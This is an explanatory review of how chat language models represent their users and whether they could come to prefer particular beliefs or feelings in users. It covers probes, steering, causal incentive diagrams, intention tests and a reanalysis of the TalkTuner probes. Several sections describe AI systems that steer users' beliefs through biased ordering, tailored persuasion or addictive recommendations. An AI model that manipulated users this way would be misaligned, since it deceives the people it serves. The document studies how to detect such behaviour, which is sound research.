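# Internal user models in chat language models and preferences over users' minds

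## What a user model is, and what it would mean to have preferences about a user's mind

A chat language model is a program that replies to a person's messages, based partly on what it has learned about that person. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model answers in euros. The user never mentioned the euro or said where they live, so the most likely explanation is that the model inferred that the user is French. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) begins with this case and points to two signs of such an inference. The first is that the model's answers are consistent with each other, since it also replies "Paris" to a question about "the capital". The second is that the answers change with the cue. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing, in Tokyo, the model would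 have answered for someone in Japan.

Such answers draw on a user model, which is information about the current user that a language model holds in its activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text) and that affects its replies. The term is much older than chatbots. Kass and Finin (1988), in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, first defined it broadly as any knowledge about the user, explicit or implicit, that a system used to improve the interaction. They then set implicit knowledge aside as uninteresting, because in the programs of their day it amounted to the designers' own assumptions, and by that standard even a FORTRAN compiler had a user model. Wahlster (1988), in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models*, also reserved the term for explicit assumptions in a dedicated part of the system. Chat models fit neither description well,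 because the model works out during the conversation that this user is French, without a designer having written that down or a separate file storing it.

A user model can be wrong. The person asking about dollars may be a retired teacher in Ohio planning a holiday. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that researchers should study who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues check their readings against the model's revealed belief, meaning what its answers show it assumes about the user.

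A model adapts when it gives different replies to different users. Much of this adaptation is welcome, since a French user presumably wants the rate in euros. For doubtful cases, Choi and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that personalized behavior is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. It is a separate, harder question whether adaptation gives a model any capacity to aim at changing what the user believes or feels.

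### Activations, probes and steering

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Software first splits the conversation into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for "rate" can contain information from "Eiffel" several sentences back. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

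The numbers in all these lists are the activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta with 5,120 activations per token at each layer. Usually no single activation represents "French". If the information is there, it is in a pattern across many activations, which takes a tool to find.

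The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They collect conversations in which they know the property, record the activations, and fit a set of weights that separates the cases. In its simplest form the probe computes

p = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations and w is the list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In a toy model with only two activations, 2 and −1, a probe for "this user is French" might have weights 1.5 and 0.5. The sum is then 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and σ converts 2.5 to about 0.92, which is the probe's estimated probability that the user is French.

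That number is easy to overinterpret. Viégas (2024), one of the researchers behind the dashboard, asked in a talk whether a probe captures attributes of users or only attributes of their words. Her example was the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", from which a probe for socioeconomic status predicts a wealthy user. A probe that relied on the name of the car would predict the same for a chauffeur who writes that he polishes one. Even when the probe is right about the person, the information may not shape the answer. As *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a successful probe shows only that someone can decode the information from the activations.

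To test that, researchers intervene. Steering means adding a vector (a list of numbers of the same length) to the activations, or removing one, to change what the model does:

x′ = x + N v

The vector v gives the direction of the push and N its strength. There are several ways to choose v. Holmov and colleagues, for instance, derive it from the difference between the average internal states for two kinds of user. In the toy model, if v is (−1, 0) and N is 3, the activations move from (2, −1) to (−1, −1), and the probe's output drops from 0.92 to about 0.12.

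That drop follows from arithmetic alone, so it establishes nothing about the model. But if the model stops quoting euros while the conversation stays word for word the same, and a random push of equal size has no such effect, then the pattern helps cause the answer. It must do so to count as a user model, because the definition requires that the information affect the replies.

### Traits and mental states

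User traits are fairly stable properties of the user, such as age, gender, nationality, education and expertise. Mental states are what the user believes, wants or feels at a given moment. The distinction matters here because a reply can change a mental state. It can correct a false belief or, if careless, cause panic, but it can't change the user's age.

People who built dialogue systems by hand ran into this difference early, because they had to decide which entries a program should keep revising. Kass and Finin, following the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones, separated objective properties such as age and sex, which should hold for a whole session, from subjective ones that change. Wahlster gives the example of a user who tells a tutoring system that San Francisco is the capital of California. The system records this as the user's belief and replies that it is wrong. Once the user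 accepts the correction, the system has to delete the entry, and when it then names Sacramento, it records a new belief. The system therefore has to track, among other things, how its own replies change what the user believes.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split in simulating users to train assistants on the resulting conversations. It divides each simulated user's state into a slow part, with values and background constraints, and a short-lived part, with mood and current concerns. Each update of the state takes in the assistant's latest reply, because a reply can change what a user believes or needs. The boundary between the parts is not sharp. The user's attitude toward the assistant is in the slow part, though one bad answer could presumably worsen it. Expertise is also stable over an afternoon but can change over a year of tutoring.

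Much of the research on user models concerns traits such as age and occupation, partly because surveys can supply the correct answers. This research bears only indirectly on whether a model could aim for a particular state of mind in a user, since a model's replies cannot change a trait like age. Information about traits can help a model predict how a reply will affect the user. For example, an explanation that calms a nurse may frighten a ten-year-old. But a model could represent a user's age and occupation without predicting that effect or representing the user's fear.

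### Acts and outcomes

"Preference" is a loaded word for software, but in a thin sense it means only a regular tendency to select some options over others. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* says that even a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room at a pleasant temperature, though it arguably does not know that these are its preferences. Saying that a language model has a preference in this sense describes how it selects replies and does not imply that it is aware.

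An act preference is a preference about what kind of reply to give, regardless of its effects, while an outcome preference is about the result, which here means what the user comes to believe or feel. Suppose a woman waiting for a biopsy result writes that she cannot stop shaking. A model that prefers to give reassurance tells her that the waiting is often the worst part and that her doctors know what they are doing. A model that prefers that she end up reassured might write the same reply.

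A single reply therefore doesn't show which of the two preferences a model has. Suppose she answers that soothing talk makes things worse, because it sounds as if people are hiding something. The model with the act preference keeps soothing her, while the model with the outcome preference tries something else, perhaps a dry account of what the laboratory does with the sample. To distinguish the two preferences, a test has to create a situation like this, where the usual act no longer produces the usual result.

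Human motivation shows the same distinction between preferring an action and preferring the goal behind it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite psychological research in which people keep the same goal but change how they pursue it when circumstances change, and they conclude that people have preferences for goals as well as for actions. The distinction also matters in designing learning systems. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), advises rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Rewarding a chat model for soothing phrases would resemble rewarding captures, since the reward would not depend on whether anyone felt better. Which preference a model acquires from a given reward is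 an empirical question.

Some preferences about outcomes are not about the user's mind. For example, a model might prefer replies that lead the user to send a grateful message. That outcome is a piece of text, and a user can type "thanks" while still frightened.

### Why the user's mind is part of the world outside the model

Counting a person's fear as part of "the world", along with exchange rates, follows a convention from reinforcement learning, where the agent is whatever makes the choices and the environment is everything else. Sutton and Barto assign anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment, no matter how much the agent knows about it. By this rule, even a robot's motors are outside the agent. A user's mind is outside a chat model for the same reason. The model chooses which words appear on the screen but cannot arbitrarily change how the user reacts to them.

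*Human-AI Safety* (2024) puts this into notation. The full state of an interaction is

z = [s, zᴬᴵ, zᴴ]

where s is the state of the world, zᴬᴵ the internal state of the AI system and zᴴ the internal state of the human, which includes current beliefs and intents. The system's action can be a chatbot's next word or sentence. The system has no direct access to zᴴ, though it can maintain a predictive model of how the human might behave.

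In these terms, a user model is part of zᴬᴵ and the user's mind is zᴴ. If a researcher steers the model by editing its activations until they represent a calm user, the user model changes, but the woman with the biopsy is as frightened as before. A preference about her mind would be a preference about zᴴ. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the premise that intelligent agents change their environments to further their objectives, and that one way to do this is to alter other people's mental states, by means ranging from persuasion to manipulation and coercion.

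### The chain that the evidence must support

Getting from an answer in euros to a preference about a user's mind takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The model represents the user.
2. The model uses that representation in forming its replies.
3. The model predicts how a possible reply would change the user's mental state. This is effect prediction.
4. The model chooses a reply because of the change it predicts. This is targeting.

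A program from the 1980s had something like the whole chain. Kass and Finin describe IMP, Jameson's system for answering questions from someone evaluating an apartment. IMP could take on a bias for or against the apartment. Before replying, it simulated how the user would interpret a proposed answer, a technique called an anticipation feedback loop, and considered how the answer would affect the user's evaluation of the apartment. With a favorable bias, it volunteered flattering details and softened the bad ones while trying to appear objective. We know IMP had these steps because Jameson designed them. Nobody writes such steps into a chat model by hand, so if they exist there, training produced them and someone has to find them.

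A speaker can target a listener's beliefs without saying anything false. Wahlster imagines a travel agent who wants to sell trips to two well-known resorts. When a customer asks for the cheapest trips, the agent names those two first, then quickly lists eight places the customer has never heard of. Every item on the list may be true, but the agent chose the order so that the customer would believe there are two cheap trips and be only vaguely aware of others.

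Each step can be present without the next. A model may represent a user's age in activations that don't affect its answer. In the exchange-rate example, the model uses the user's inferred nationality, but nothing suggests that it estimates how the word "euros" will affect the user's beliefs or mood. A model might also predict accurately, when asked, how someone's friend would take bad news, yet never use such predictions to choose its own words. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective, a condition that theorists have tried to formalize. Influence that is only a side effect doesn't count as targeting, even if it is strong.

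Targeting, or choosing a reply for its predicted effect on the user's mind, would not by itself show that a model has a preference about that effect. If a user types "cheer me up" and the model picks a joke because it predicts the joke will improve her mood, it may simply be following her request. Evidence of an outcome preference would have to come from cases where nobody asked for the effect, such as a model that consistently chose replies that left users calmer or more convinced, even at the expense of some accuracy.

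## Theory: what a system needs in order to steer a person's beliefs or feelings

Targeting a mental state requires four things:

1. a representation of the mental state, such as how strongly someone believes a claim
2. effect prediction for each possible reply
3. a ranking of the resulting states, so that some count as better than others
4. choice by that ranking

A ranking alone is not enough. A man may badly want his brother to stop worrying but have no idea what would help.

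The representation can be about people in general rather than one particular person. The designer of an anti-smoking poster can think about what passers-by will believe after reading it without knowing anything about any one of them. This matters later, when we ask whether targeting requires a user model.

### A causal diagram of persuasion

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to work out what a system stands to gain from influencing something. Such a diagram consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow means that one variable affects another. One variable is the system's decision. Another is its utility, the number that training pushes the system to maximize. For a system that tries to convince users of a claim, a simple diagram has two paths:

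expertise → messages → reply → later belief → utility

expertise → later belief

The user's expertise affects what she writes, which the system reads before choosing a reply. The reply affects what she believes afterwards, and that belief determines the utility. Expertise also affects her later belief directly, because novices and experts react differently to the same reply.

In this diagram, the user model is whatever the system infers about her expertise from her messages. Effect prediction is knowing how the reply and her expertise together produce her later belief. The arrow from later belief to utility represents the ranking, and a system chooses by that ranking if it picks the reply with the highest expected utility.

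Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when a system can affect its utility by way of some variable X. Their informal test is to imagine that the system could choose how its decision affects X, independently of everything else the decision does, and to ask whether that choice would matter. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

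Here o is what the system has observed, and X_d is the value X would take under decision d. The right side is the utility the system expects from its normal decision. The left side is the utility it expects if X alone responds as if the decision had been d, while everything else stays the same.

They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The user's later belief meets this condition. The user's expertise doesn't, because no arrow leads to it from the system's reply, even though the system might do better if all its users were novices. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to control users' mental states but not their traits.

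The paper's example is a recommender system that selects posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence those opinions. For instance, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions would help the system get more clicks. Mere side effects don't create an incentive, because no arrow leads from them to the utility.

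A path through the user's beliefs in the diagram shows only that the system could have an incentive to change them. If every reply changed those beliefs by the same amount, the diagram would have the same arrows, but the system would gain nothing by choosing one reply over another. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, which requires numbers as well as a diagram.

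### A worked example

Suppose that a system's utility is the change in how strongly a user believes some claim X, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can reply with evidence or with reassurance. Half of its users are novices and half are experts, and the (invented) effects are:

| Reply | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Reassurance | +0.4 | −0.1 |

A system that can't tell novices from experts has to treat everyone alike. Giving everyone evidence produces an average gain of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.20, and reassuring everyone produces (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so the system gives everyone evidence. A system with a perfect user model reassures the novices and gives the experts evidence, for an average gain of (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35. Knowing the user's expertise therefore raises the average gain by 0.15.

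Real user models make mistakes. If the system identifies each group correctly with probability q and acts on its guess, its average gain is

½[0.4q + 0.1(1 − q)] + ½[0.3q − 0.1(1 − q)] = 0.35q

This is 0.28 at 80% accuracy, and it exceeds 0.20, the gain from giving everyone evidence, only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. Between 50% (guessing) and 57%, the best policy is to ignore the guess. A probe might then find some information about expertise in the activations even though the system is right not to use it.

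The system in this example needs no information about the user's initial belief, because the gains are the same for everyone in a group. This is a simplification, because a belief that starts at 0.9 can't rise by 0.4. A real persuader would presumably benefit from knowing the user's current belief as well as the trait.

A second system might follow the rule "reassure novices and give everyone else evidence". With the same user model, it sends the same replies and gains the same 0.35, but it doesn't rank beliefs or make predictions about them. Training on user feedback could in principle produce either system, and we couldn't tell which from any number of ordinary conversations.

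As in the biopsy example, the two systems behave differently when the effects of the replies change. Suppose a novice writes that reassurance always makes her more doubtful, and reassuring her would in fact lower her belief in X by 0.2. The system that ranks beliefs switches to giving evidence, which raises her belief by 0.1, while the system with the rule keeps reassuring her because she is still a novice.

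### Changing the effects and fixing the outcome

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They propose this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. In their simplest example, a mouse on ice chooses between going left and right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse heads right. If it slipped the wrong way three-quarters of the time, and had time to learn this, it would head left. They contrast such systems with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

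The rule "reassure novices" resembles the rock, but how the rule was produced also matters. Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, and they treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. If developers trained a chat model to raise people's belief in X and it learned to reassure novices, retraining it on different people would produce a different rule. The training process would be aiming at people's beliefs even though the finished model was not.

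A chat model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can still respond to what they write. Researchers can therefore change the effects within a conversation, as in the case of the doubtful novice. If the model then switches from reassurance to evidence, they would have to interpret that carefully. The model may just be following a longer rule, "reassure novices unless they object". It may be treating her complaint about reassurance as a request to stop. Or her remark may have changed the user model, because someone who reflects on her own reactions may no longer sound like a novice.

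Researchers can control for some of this. They can use a probe to check that the model still represents the user as a novice. They can also have the user ask for reassurance but mention that it tends to leave her less convinced of X. An obliging model would reassure her, while a model that ranks her belief in X above her request would give evidence. A longer rule is harder to rule out and would require testing many different changes, preferably ones unlikely to occur in training. A model that fails to switch may still have the preference but not foresee the effect of its response.

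Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that keeps the outcome fixed instead. By their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

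For the novice, the equivalent is to guarantee that her belief in X will rise by 0.4 whatever the system replies. The outcome-driven system then has no reason to prefer reassurance, while the rule still requires it. But the outcome-driven system might keep giving reassurance anyway. Ward and colleagues therefore prove that their behavioral test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility only under two assumptions. The agent must respond optimally to every change in its environment, and it must depart from an alternative only when it gains something.

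They apply the test to a program that learned the video game CoinRun, where the aim is to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the program, the program still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been sufficient reason for its behavior. A program trained with coins in varied places did adapt. A chat model trained only with novices who liked reassurance would be in a similar position to the first program, since the rule and the goal would always have earned the same reward.

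Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. But the test gave a strange result in a demonstration where the outcome was a mental state. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

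They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Almost any sentence that a researcher adds to tell a chat model what the user believes could also have unintended effects, so a single pair of prompts is weak evidence.

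### Ends, means and missing arrows

A system that passes these tests may still influence belief only as a means to something else. Suppose users who believe X tend to buy a product, and the system's utility is the number of sales. It would adapt its replies to whatever raised belief in X. Kenton and colleagues' test for this is to cut the link from a variable to everything that follows from it and see whether the agent still adapts. In their example, if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how the ice worked. Similarly, if sales no longer depended on belief, a system whose utility was only sales would stop choosing replies by their effect on belief. A system that continued to do so would have an outcome preference about the user's mind for its own sake.

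This result depends on which variables the researchers include in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues note that if the real utility is missing, their procedure will instead label the variables that feed into it as utilities. For example, if a study measured belief but not sales, a salesman who persuades customers only to make sales would appear to value their belief for its own sake.

A diagram can also leave out an influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender whose designers reward it for predicted clicks to remove its incentive to influence users' opinions. If the designers fitted the predictor to past users' behavior, a change in how recommendations sway people would change the predictor, and therefore the recommendations. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people, though no path in the original diagram shows this. They conclude that the graphical method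 is reliable only when no rule governing the rest of the system changes in response to another.

### Is a user model a precondition?

A system seems to need a model of a user in order to steer the user's beliefs or feelings. This idea has a precursor in the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial.

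They prove a stronger result about regret, which is the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If an agent keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to its environment, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The reconstruction is exact if the policies are optimal, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

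The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances, and it requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything else that affects the utility. A program that classifies X-rays satisfies this assumption because its classification doesn't change the patient's bones. Persuasion violates it because persuasion works by changing the user's mind. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can do without this assumption. Judging by its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), provides such an extension. The 2024 theorem alone doesn't show that a good persuader must have a model of its audience.

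Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do consider agents that change their environment. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and always achieves at least 1 − δ times the best possible success rate. They show how to estimate P, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, from the agent's choices alone. The method presents the agent with either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent will go for the likelier one. The error of the estimate is at most

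√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, the bound is about 0.075. It tightens as the agent gets better or handles longer sequences. Even so, a very competent agent may not have learned how to deal with rare events, such as a novice becoming doubtful when reassured.

These assumptions fit human users poorly. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, its probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. No system fully observes a user's mind, and someone who has seen through a sales trick may never return to their earlier state. The follow-up *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) appears from its title to address limited observation.

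Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, its policy gives no useful information about these probabilities, even if the policy is optimal. The system in the worked example is such an agent, since it gives one reply to produce one immediate effect. We can infer from its choice that reassurance works better than evidence on novices, but not that the gains are 0.4 and 0.1. Such an agent may still have an accurate model, but its success doesn't prove that it does.

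Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean predictions of how actions change the environment, excluding representations of its current state. For a chat model, this corresponds to effect prediction, so even where the theorems apply, the world model they describe is not a user model. The theorems also don't address which effects an agent prefers, because the agent in the 2025 paper gets its goals from outside. A system that could make people believe X if asked might be equally good at making them doubt it.

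A system can steer beliefs with a fixed message, so a user model is not a precondition. In the worked example, giving evidence to everyone raises belief by 0.20 on average without any information about the current user. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and each will watch either what they prefer or anything addictive. Showing everyone addictive content therefore gets as much watching as matching each user's taste. By their definition, a recommender that does this intends people to watch, since it would have no reason to show addictive content if they were certain to watch anyway. A system could likewise learn that one story convinces nearly everybody and tell it for that reason, which would be targeting without a user model.

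Steering therefore requires a user model only when the system tailors its replies to the user. If the best reply differs between users, a system can do better than the best uniform reply only by using information about the user. It also needs such information to notice that reassurance has stopped working on a particular novice. A test within a single conversation could therefore miss a system that prefers that users hold a certain belief but always uses the same message to produce it.

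Even a perfect user model is not sufficient for targeting either. The rule about novices uses a user model to change beliefs very effectively, without predicting effects or doing any ranking.

### An internal state or a pattern in behavior

How much evidence is enough depends partly on what a preference is. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* describes two opposing views about belief, and a similar division applies to preferences. Realists think that asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a particular virus. There is a fact inside the person, and an observer can make good guesses about it. On the opposing view, which Dennett calls interpretationism, the question is more like asking whether someone has style or talent.

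Dennett's own account is based on the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The attribution isn't arbitrary, because how well the stance predicts a system for a given observer is an objective fact, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online exposition of his work, emphasizes. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is an abstract point rather than a physical part of an object, but physicists have good reason to use it. For contrast, he defined his "lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

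One objection is that this condition is too loose, since even thermostats meet it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter one, under which talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The rule about novices fails this stricter condition because "it wants people to believe X" adds nothing to a description of the rule. But suppose a model reassured novices, gave experts data, told skeptics about its own doubts, and dropped any method that stopped working. These replies might have nothing in common except that they all raised belief in X.

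*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the behavioral view by measuring how accurately we can predict a system's behavior if we assume it has a goal. This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, which the paper presents as an advantage over the yes-or-no verdicts of Kenton and colleagues. Their procedure can also give different answers for two versions of essentially the same causal model.

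On the behavioral view, the best evidence that a model has an outcome preference would be that "this model prefers users to believe X" predicted its replies better than any comparably simple rule across a wide range of conversations. These would have to include conversations where the usual effects of the model's replies had changed. The model's activations would matter only for predicting its behavior in untested cases.

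A realist would take the same results as a reason to look inside the model for activations that represent the user's predicted mental state, and for a further part of the computation that ranks those states. If researchers reversed the ranking by steering, the model should start choosing the replies that it predicts will lower belief in X, for novices and experts alike. A probe that only detected "this user is doubtful" would be much weaker evidence that the model has such a ranking.

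The realist can argue from how behavior, goals and world models fit together. Richens and colleagues observe that planning derives behavior from a goal and a world model, that inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behavior and a world model, and that their own method recovers a world model from behavior and a goal. Each derives one of the three from the other two. Behavior alone may fit several combinations of goal and world model. For example, a system that reassures a novice may prefer that she believe X and correctly predict that reassurance will lead her to believe it, or it may prefer that she doubt X and wrongly predict that reassurance will lead her to doubt it.

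A defender of the behavioral view can reply that observing more behavior would show which explanation is right, since the second system would presumably act differently once it learned of its mistake. That seems right for a system that gets such feedback and learns from it. But a chat model often never finds out what a user came to believe, so the two explanations could fit its behavior equally well for a long time. Evidence from the activations about what the model predicts would then help even someone who thinks a preference is only a pattern in behavior.

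## Probing studies: reading a user's traits from the model's activations

The first step in the chain is that a chat model represents its user. For traits, later studies build on the work of Chen and colleagues, who trained probes to test whether the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B contain information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were groundwork for TalkTuner, their dashboard that shows people what a chatbot infers about them.

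### The TalkTuner probes

To train probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose traits they already knew. They found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model) and LLaMa2Chat write conversations between an assistant and an invented user. A typical prompt specified that the user was male and asked the model to make sure the conversation reflected this. This produced 13,900 conversations averaging 7.5 turns: 4,000 for age, 2,400 for gender, 4,500 for education and 3,000 for socioeconomic status. Each trait had two to four categories. The age categories were child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

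As a check, GPT-4 classified the users' traits from the finished conversations. Its answers matched the assigned labels in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. For education, its answers were inconclusive unless the user stated their level.

Chen and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token, where the model would next name the trait. They then trained logistic probes on 80% of the conversations, separately for each layer, and tested them on the other 20%. The best accuracies were 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. They also trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's last message, without the extra sentence. They called these control probes because they meant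 to use them for steering. Their accuracies were between 0.91 and 0.96.

The model was much worse than the probes at identifying these traits when asked. It declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations, and its accuracy was 0.10. Forcing it to begin its answer with a phrase like the appended sentence raised its accuracy for gender to 0.86, but its accuracy for education was still only 0.45.

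But a probe could score well just by detecting telltale words, like the Rolls-Royce in Viégas's example. Chen and colleagues take the general rise in accuracy from earlier to later layers as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence because the last token is "is" in every conversation, so a probe there can detect nothing about the user until the layers have brought in information from earlier tokens. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the later layers only tallied telltale words.

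A more persuasive test used human writing, in the form of Reddit comments that people had not written to reveal their gender. For each of 3,044 users of known gender, Chen and colleagues put five comments into a message to the model and applied the gender probes without retraining them. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 (the average of its accuracy for men and for women, so guessing scores 0.50), and the control probe reached 0.70.

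They also had 19 people chat with the model. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Every participant had a degree, 17 were under 35, and 11 were women. If none was over 64, always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have done better, scoring about 86%.

### How much the wording gives away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026), an independent researcher, argues that the meaning of an accuracy such as 0.94 depends on how much anyone could have predicted without the model. Garg proposes comparing every probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a set of simple inputs, chosen in advance, predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The gap between them, called the headroom, is the range in which a probe can show that the model has added something.

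For a quantity measured on a scale, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. If T is the quantity, O the simple inputs and I the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once we know O, and E takes the average over all cases. If O determines T completely, no variation remains and the floor is 1. If O is irrelevant to T, the floor is 0. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

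U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it does only as well as the simple inputs, and below 0 if it does worse. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

The ceiling matters because a low score can come from the data rather than the model. Garg trained small models on a statistical problem with exactly computable reference points, and then changed the data. A probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe was still recovering about four-fifths of the headroom, so the lower score doesn't show that the model's representation had deteriorated.

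For the TalkTuner traits, Garg computed the floor with a classifier that uses no language model. It weighs how often single words, pairs of adjacent words and short runs of characters occur in a conversation. Garg trained it on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and compared it with their published reading probes:

| Trait | Chance | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Normalized score |
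|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Wording alone predicts the traits almost as well as the probes do. The four reading probes score within the interval for wording alone, and the four control probes score below the floor.

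Gender shows how the normalized score works. Garg can't estimate the ceiling for these conversations and sets it to 1, the highest possible value. With the rounded figures in the table, the score is

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The word counter gets eight conversations in a hundred wrong and the probe gets six wrong, so the probe makes about a quarter fewer errors. Garg's figure of 0.27 comes from unrounded numbers. On 480 test conversations, the number Chen and colleagues used for gender, the difference is about ten conversations.

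With so little headroom, small changes in the floor change the score a lot. The score for gender would be 0.45 if the floor were 0.89, the lower end of its interval, and zero if the floor were 0.94, the upper end. For age, the rounded figures give a score of 0, while Garg reports 0.11. Garg therefore puts more weight on the direct comparison of accuracies than on the normalized scores.

The word counter does about as well on the invented users' turns alone (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what those users write. Garg also trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat. Its accuracy was then 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversation. This seems right for age and socioeconomic status, because a word counter trained and tested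 only on LLaMa2Chat's conversations does better, with 0.93 and 0.97. But that word counter gets only 0.77 for gender, so gender is apparently harder to detect in LLaMa2Chat's conversations, whichever model's conversations the word counter is trained on.

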